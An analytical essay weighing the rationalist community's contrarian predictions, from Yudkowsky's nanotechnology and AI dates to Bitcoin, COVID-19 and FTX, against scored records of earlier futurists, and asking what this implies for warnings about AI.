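Dan has four times as many successes as Cara and four times as many errors. If each win pays back 20 units, his 25 wins return 500 units on a stake of 200, while Cara's six return 120 on a stake of ten. If each win pays back 5 units, Dan gets back only 125 and loses money. They each make a profit of 50 units when a win pays back 10, and Dan needs a payment of at least 8 per win to avoid a loss.

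Counting errors is also an imperfect guide. Someone who answered no to every question would make 50 errors, only two more than Cara, without foreseeing anything. A test that rewards overall accuracy gives people little reason to look for surprises.

Dan picks better than chance. Of his 200 predictions, 25 came true (12.5%), whereas 200 questions picked at random would have produced about ten successes (5%). A payment of 20 is fair for a 5% chance, so he profits when the odds are set as if his picks were no better than average. A payment of 5 is fair for a 20% chance, so at those odds he would lose money. Even while he profits, he would badly mislead his friends if he told them he was 90% sure of each pick.

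Cara could earn far more than Dan by making bigger bets. If she spread the same 200 units over her ten predictions, and a win paid back 20 times the stake, she would make 2,200 units. Dan's approach is better only when nobody can put much money on any one prediction, or when missing a surprise does far more harm than a false alarm.

Distinguishing Dan's modest skill from luck takes many predictions. A group with his skill that makes ten independent contrarian predictions will get exactly one right about 38% of the time. A group that picks at random from claims with a 5% chance of being true will get exactly one right about 32% of the time, so one success in ten is almost no evidence of skill. Four successes would be about 24 times likelier with Dan's skill than with random picks, provided that nobody chose the ten predictions after seeing the results.

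## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Nobody picked these nine cases at random. Several are recommendations, which count as successes here if following them paid off.

| Claim | Date | Stated probability | Who held it | Stake | Result | Did the stated reason hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing will arrive by about 2010 | 1999 | 95% for 2002–2020 | Yudkowsky and some other Extropians | His career, and part of the case for the Singularity Institute | Failed | No |
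| Smarter-than-human AI will arrive around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | None | Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute | Donations and years of work | Failed | No |
| Cryonics is plainly worth buying | 2008 | None from Yudkowsky; experienced members averaged 12–15% | Yudkowsky; under 2% of members signed up | About $300 a year | Undecided | Unknown |
| Bitcoin is worth more than its price of about $1 | 2011 | At most 0.1% that it would replace a national currency | Gwern, Moldbug and some LessWrong readers | Little or nothing for most | Succeeded | No |
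| Bankman-Fried is honest and his fortune will last | Up to 2022 | None | Mainly effective altruists | Jobs, plans, reputations and deposits | Failed | No |
| COVID-19 is dangerous enough to prepare for | Early 2020 | Rarely any | Piper, Falkovich, Dai and others | Supplies and some investments | Succeeded | Yes |
| Taubes is right about diet and most specialists are wrong | 2009 | None | Yudkowsky | Some reputation | Mostly failed | Mostly not |
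| Japan's monetary policy is far too tight | Before 2013 | None | Yudkowsky, following several well-known economists | Some reputation | Partly succeeded | Partly |
| Much brighter light treats winter depression better than a light box | 2017 | None | Yudkowsky | The price of the bulbs | Undecided | Unknown |

Only two of the claims, about Bitcoin and COVID-19, clearly succeeded. The claim about Japan was partly right, four others failed, and two are undecided. COVID-19 is the only case where the reasoning also clearly proved right, since infections kept multiplying as Falkovich had expected.

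Very few of the people making these claims gave a probability. Yudkowsky's 95% for nanotechnology is the highest in the table, and he was wrong. Gwern's 0.1% is the lowest, but it was only for Bitcoin replacing a currency, which hasn't happened. With so few numbers, nobody can check whether the claims came true about as often as their backers expected.

### Leaders, members and money

Yudkowsky was the main advocate of six of the nine claims. Three failed, two are undecided, and he was partly right about Japan. The two clear successes came mainly from other people.

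The cases were selected in ways that make them weak evidence that the community does better when it ignores its founder, Yudkowsky. Garfinkel chose the nanotechnology and AI forecasts because they were mistakes, which makes Yudkowsky look worse than a fair sample would. Yudkowsky himself chose the examples of diet, Japanese monetary policy and light therapy, so they should make him look better, and they include one partial success. The warning about AI was also largely his, and including it would make his record look much better.

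Ordinary members were more cautious than he was, at least on the two subjects where surveys recorded their beliefs. They put the Singularity more than half a century after his date and thought cryonics would probably fail, though their caution doesn't show that they were more accurate. For the other claims, the evidence is mostly what a few people wrote, so statements about what "the rationalists believed" are often based on the views of three or four of them.

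Members also acted on few of these beliefs. Hardly any signed up for cryonics, and most of those who read about Bitcoin in 2011 didn't buy it. FTX was the main exception, probably because acting on that belief was easy. Buying a bitcoin in 2011 took hours of work, while a researcher who trusted the Future Fund only had to accept its money and make plans. People's commitments are therefore a poor guide to how strongly they believed.

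The largest commitments went to claims that failed, but that doesn't mean everyone should have stuck to small bets. Yudkowsky founded his institute partly out of fear of nanotechnology, and it went on to do much of the early work on AI safety. Some of that work was useful even though his deadline was wrong.

The cases differ most in who bore the losses. Someone who bought ten bitcoins at 91 cents each could lose $9.10. Someone who pays $300 a year for cryonics for fifty years and is never revived has lost $15,000. These people knew the most they could lose and agreed to risk it. FTX's customers lost about $8 billion on gambles they hadn't been told about. An expected-value calculation can look equally good in all of these cases, because it adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them.

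By that standard, the riskiest idea in the table was Yudkowsky's willingness to accept even odds on superintelligent AI to escape the dangers of nanotechnology. The idea did no harm, but he was proposing to gamble with everyone's life.

FTX also differs from the rest because the main question was whether to trust a person. A chemist can test Drexler's ideas whether or not Drexler is honest. Yudkowsky relied on Taubes's judgement to some extent, but Hallquist could check Taubes's claims against what nutritionists had published. Bankman-Fried was willing to lie to people who questioned him, and he could talk about expected value as fluently as they could. Skill at evaluating arguments offers little protection against that. One case can't show that rationalists are worse at judging people than at judging ideas, and Sequoia's partners, who judge founders for a living, did no better.

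### What nine cases can prove

Suppose that 10% of contrarian claims succeed, and that someone with no special insight picks nine of them. The chance that none succeeds is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, and the chance that exactly one does is 9 × 0.1 × 0.9⁸, which is also about 39%. That leaves about 23% for two or more. Counting Japan as a success makes three, and leaving out the two undecided claims makes the total seven, so there are several possible answers:

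| Result | If 10% of such claims succeed | If 20% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more successes in nine | 23% | 56% |
| Three or more successes in nine | 5% | 26% |
| Two or more successes in seven | 15% | 42% |
| Three or more successes in seven | 3% | 15% |

An admirer of the community can cite the 3% figure and say that luck is a very unlikely explanation, while a critic can cite the 56% figure from the same nine cases and say that a person choosing blindly would usually do as well.

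Nobody knows the base rate, and it can't be the same for every claim. Milton Friedman and Paul Krugman had already said that Japanese policy was too tight, so that claim had a much better chance than one in five. The prediction that within eleven years a machine would be able to build almost anything atom by atom probably had a much worse chance than one in ten. FTX hardly belongs in the calculation, because trusting it was the conventional view.

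Two successes in seven give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 71% for the underlying success rate. That range is too wide to distinguish someone who is nearly always wrong from someone who usually beats the experts.

The calculation also treats the claims as independent, which they are not. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner partly because he thought nanotechnology was progressing quickly, and many cryonicists were counting on nanotechnology to revive them. As an extreme example, suppose the nine claims form three groups of three, and the claims in each group have a 10% chance of all succeeding and otherwise all fail. At least three claims then succeed if any group does, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, compared with 5% for independent claims. The real claims are less closely connected, but any such connection makes an impressive score easier to get by luck.

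Adding AI as a tenth case wouldn't help. The community is famous largely because its warning about AI now looks prescient, so any list of its predictions was bound to include AI.

### Two verdicts on earlier futurists

Other people have made many more predictions about distant technologies. Karnofsky hired the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three best-known science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. He chose them because they were famous for entertaining stories rather than accurate forecasts. Arb ignored the stories and searched about a third of their non-fiction. Karnofsky then counted the predictions for at least thirty years ahead. Most had no clear date, so Arb had to estimate one.

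| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, counting the ambiguous as wrong | Share of difficult predictions right, leaving out the ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Karnofsky thought this record was fine and was most impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents and books on their telephone screens. Heinlein did much worse, and Karnofsky thought many of his correct predictions were obvious, such as that there would be no time travel.

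Dan Luu reached nearly the opposite conclusion by starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He scored Kurzweil at 7% for accuracy, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10%. The other five he examined had written too vaguely, looked too far ahead or made too few predictions to be scored properly. Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu* summarized Luu as arguing that futurists have a bad record overall, and that this counts against present-day attempts to predict the distant future.

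Luu grades more strictly than Karnofsky. He gives no credit for near misses or for saying that something "may well" happen. But the rule on near misses can't explain much of the gap between their results. Even if every ambiguous prediction counts as wrong, the novelists' scores fall by only four to nine percentage points, and Heinlein's is still nearly three times Dixon's. Most of the difference must come from whom Luu and Karnofsky studied and which sentences they accepted as predictions.

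Karnofsky and Luu can be compared more directly on Kurzweil, whom they both judged. Karnofsky relied on a project in which volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and reported that 52% were flatly false. Luu noticed that this was the percentage of ratings, not of predictions, and that volunteers had chosen which predictions to skip. When he averaged the ratings for each prediction, only three of the 105 came out as true. Luu was right about the mistake, but averaging also distorts the results, because it moves any prediction that divided the volunteers towards the middle of the scale. By his method, only 32 predictions, or 30%, came out as false. Kurzweil's record is poor by either method, though how poor depends heavily on how the ratings are combined.

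The grades also depend partly on the grader's judgment. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used a language model to extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Ten of the predictions matched Arb's. The model was generally harsher than Arb at first, and even after Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, it gave only seven of the ten the same score.

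Arb offered money to anyone who found an error, and its scores were disputed in the comments on Karnofsky's post. One reader pointed out that Arb had given Heinlein credit for predicting that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft. Arb's data collector changed the score to ambiguous and offered him $10, but the reader thought it should be a complete miss. The same reader also objected to the score for Heinlein's forecast of space travel. The data collector replied that Heinlein had meant mass travel, with old people retiring to the Moon, and the reader accepted that this made a difference.

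The rationalists were right in two or three of seven decided cases (29% or 43%), about the same as the novelists' scores. The comparison is loose because monetary policy and a cryptocurrency exchange have little to do with predicting technology. The two claims most like Asimov's or Kurzweil's are the early dates for nanotechnology and the Singularity, and both failed. Both also fit the pattern Luu describes in poor forecasters, who apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything.

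*Futurism's Track Record* adds that past futurists showed little ability to predict the long-term social consequences of new technology. Bitcoin, for example, runs on software that worked as its early supporters had hoped, but people mostly use it as an investment, not as money.

The economist Bryan Caplan has the best score Luu reports, having won all 23 of his bets. He mostly bets against other people's wild claims. At least one of his wins was lucky: in 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left at the end of January 2020. His record is much better than anyone else's in this report, but someone who bets this way will almost never be the first to notice that something strange is about to happen.

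### Whether to listen to unreliable thinkers

Alexander made the case for people with the opposite habit in *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019). He imagined a box that produces a scientific hypothesis at the press of a button. Half of the hypotheses are false and half are as important as relativity. He argued that the box would be the most valuable object in the world, because scientists could test each hypothesis and discard the false ones. He guessed that this would still be true if only 1% of the hypotheses were good.

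Alexander thought original thinkers were like the box. Isaac Newton discovered the law of gravity and also looked for hidden codes in the Bible. Lynn Margulis transformed cell biology by arguing that parts of our cells descend from bacteria, and she also doubted that HIV causes AIDS. Alexander thought their successes and failures came from the same willingness to find patterns that others had missed. He therefore argued that one good original idea should be enough to make someone worth reading, however many bad ones come with it. But he accepted that ninety-nine stupid ideas are a reason to look harder for flaws in the hundredth.

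On this view, most of the rationalists' failures did not matter much. Yudkowsky's lighting idea is almost exactly what Alexander had in mind, because it was cheap and easy to test, and people with winter depression lost nothing when the trial was disappointing.

But testing often takes a long time. A commenter recalled spending tens of hours checking one scholar's work, in a field close to his own. If it takes 20 hours to check an idea and 1% are good, a reader will spend an average of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, to find each good one. Another commenter suggested leaving this to a few "angel investors", who would look at wild ideas early and share the ones that survived. This seems a sensible division of labour, and would mean that most people should ignore most contrarians most of the time.

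A commenter called Anna raised a more serious objection. She had often used Alexander's argument herself. When people complained that a certain member of the community reasoned badly, she had told them to keep listening to him for his good ideas, and she now regretted it. She argued that a community can't re-examine everything, so it has to treat some claims as settled when all its trusted thinkers agree, and it therefore needs a way for thinkers to lose that trust. She also thought a manipulative person could disrupt someone's thinking for years, and that group members who share what they know can spot such people more easily than each listener can alone.

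Alexander mostly agreed. He had been thinking about books, and wished he had said more about meeting people in person, where charisma is harder to resist. He also saw that gullible readers would not recognise themselves in any warning he added.

In 2021 Anna withdrew much of her objection and apologized for her part in excluding the man. She wrote that he had been criticizing her and other leading members, and that she was sure this had influenced what she said about him, though she had not been conscious of it. She now thought a community should give adults more information and let them decide whom to talk to, rather than try to protect them by discouraging contact. Watching American health officials during the pandemic had helped change her mind.

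As Anna's second thoughts show, the people who do the vetting can use it to get rid of their critics. But this doesn't excuse what happened with FTX. Bankman-Fried's former colleagues had told effective altruist leaders that he was dishonest, yet most of the people who were about to depend on his money for their jobs never heard this. The leaders failed by Anna's earlier standard because they kept promoting him, and by her later one because they didn't share what they knew.

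Alexander's argument applies to ideas that people can test before relying on them. Customers of an exchange can't test its owner's honesty before they deposit money, and one brilliant insight from him doesn't justify trusting him with their savings.

### What follows for the warning about AI

Being the first to ask whether AI could kill everyone takes a different ability from estimating how likely that is, and the evidence for the two abilities is very unequal.

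Karnofsky is interested in old futurists because of AI. He argues that AI forecasts deserve serious attention even if nobody knows whether they are as good as Asimov's or as bad as Heinlein's. On difficult predictions, Asimov scored 48% and Heinlein 6%. A reader who thought AI forecasts equally likely to match either record would give them a 27% chance of being right, which would be very high for something that could transform the world.

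The 27% figure shouldn't be taken literally. One commenter pointed out that Karnofsky's claims about AI were much wilder than Asimov's predictions, so they may have a much lower success rate. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because even a 2% chance of a catastrophe on that scale would justify a great deal of work.

Karnofsky also expects modern AI forecasts to be better than the novelists' guesses, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them and state their probabilities. Some of those researchers worked for him, so he had a reason to think well of the results. In the comments, John Wentworth guessed that such reports might be worse than the novelists' predictions, because their writers want to look respectable as well as be right. Luu criticised one model that Karnofsky used. Its probability of transformative AI ranged from 34% to 88%, depending largely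 on how much cheaper computing becomes, a figure that Luu thought the modellers had simply guessed. That is a strong reason to avoid quoting a precise probability, but it does little to show that the question isn't worth studying.

If the rationalists were merely lucky, and AI was an unlikely prediction that happened to come true, they would deserve less admiration and their next unusual cause would deserve less attention. But their arguments about AI would be just as good, and anyone could still examine them.

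The nine cases suggest that if rationalists have a talent, it is for noticing things. Gwern saw that Bitcoin might be badly underpriced, and Falkovich saw that his readers were waiting for permission to worry. Neither estimated the size of what he had noticed very well. Gwern missed the route by which the price would rise, and Falkovich's death rate was at least twice the true one. Yudkowsky's estimates for nanotechnology and the Singularity were much worse. Ngo's advice to take Yudkowsky's ideas seriously is therefore compatible with Garfinkel's advice not to adopt his probabilities.

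The AI warning contains claims of both kinds. In 2000, when few computer scientists were interested, it was worth asking whether machines would become extremely capable and whether their makers might struggle to control them. Putting the chance of human extinction at 5% or 95% is an estimate, and having raised the question early is almost no evidence that either figure is right.
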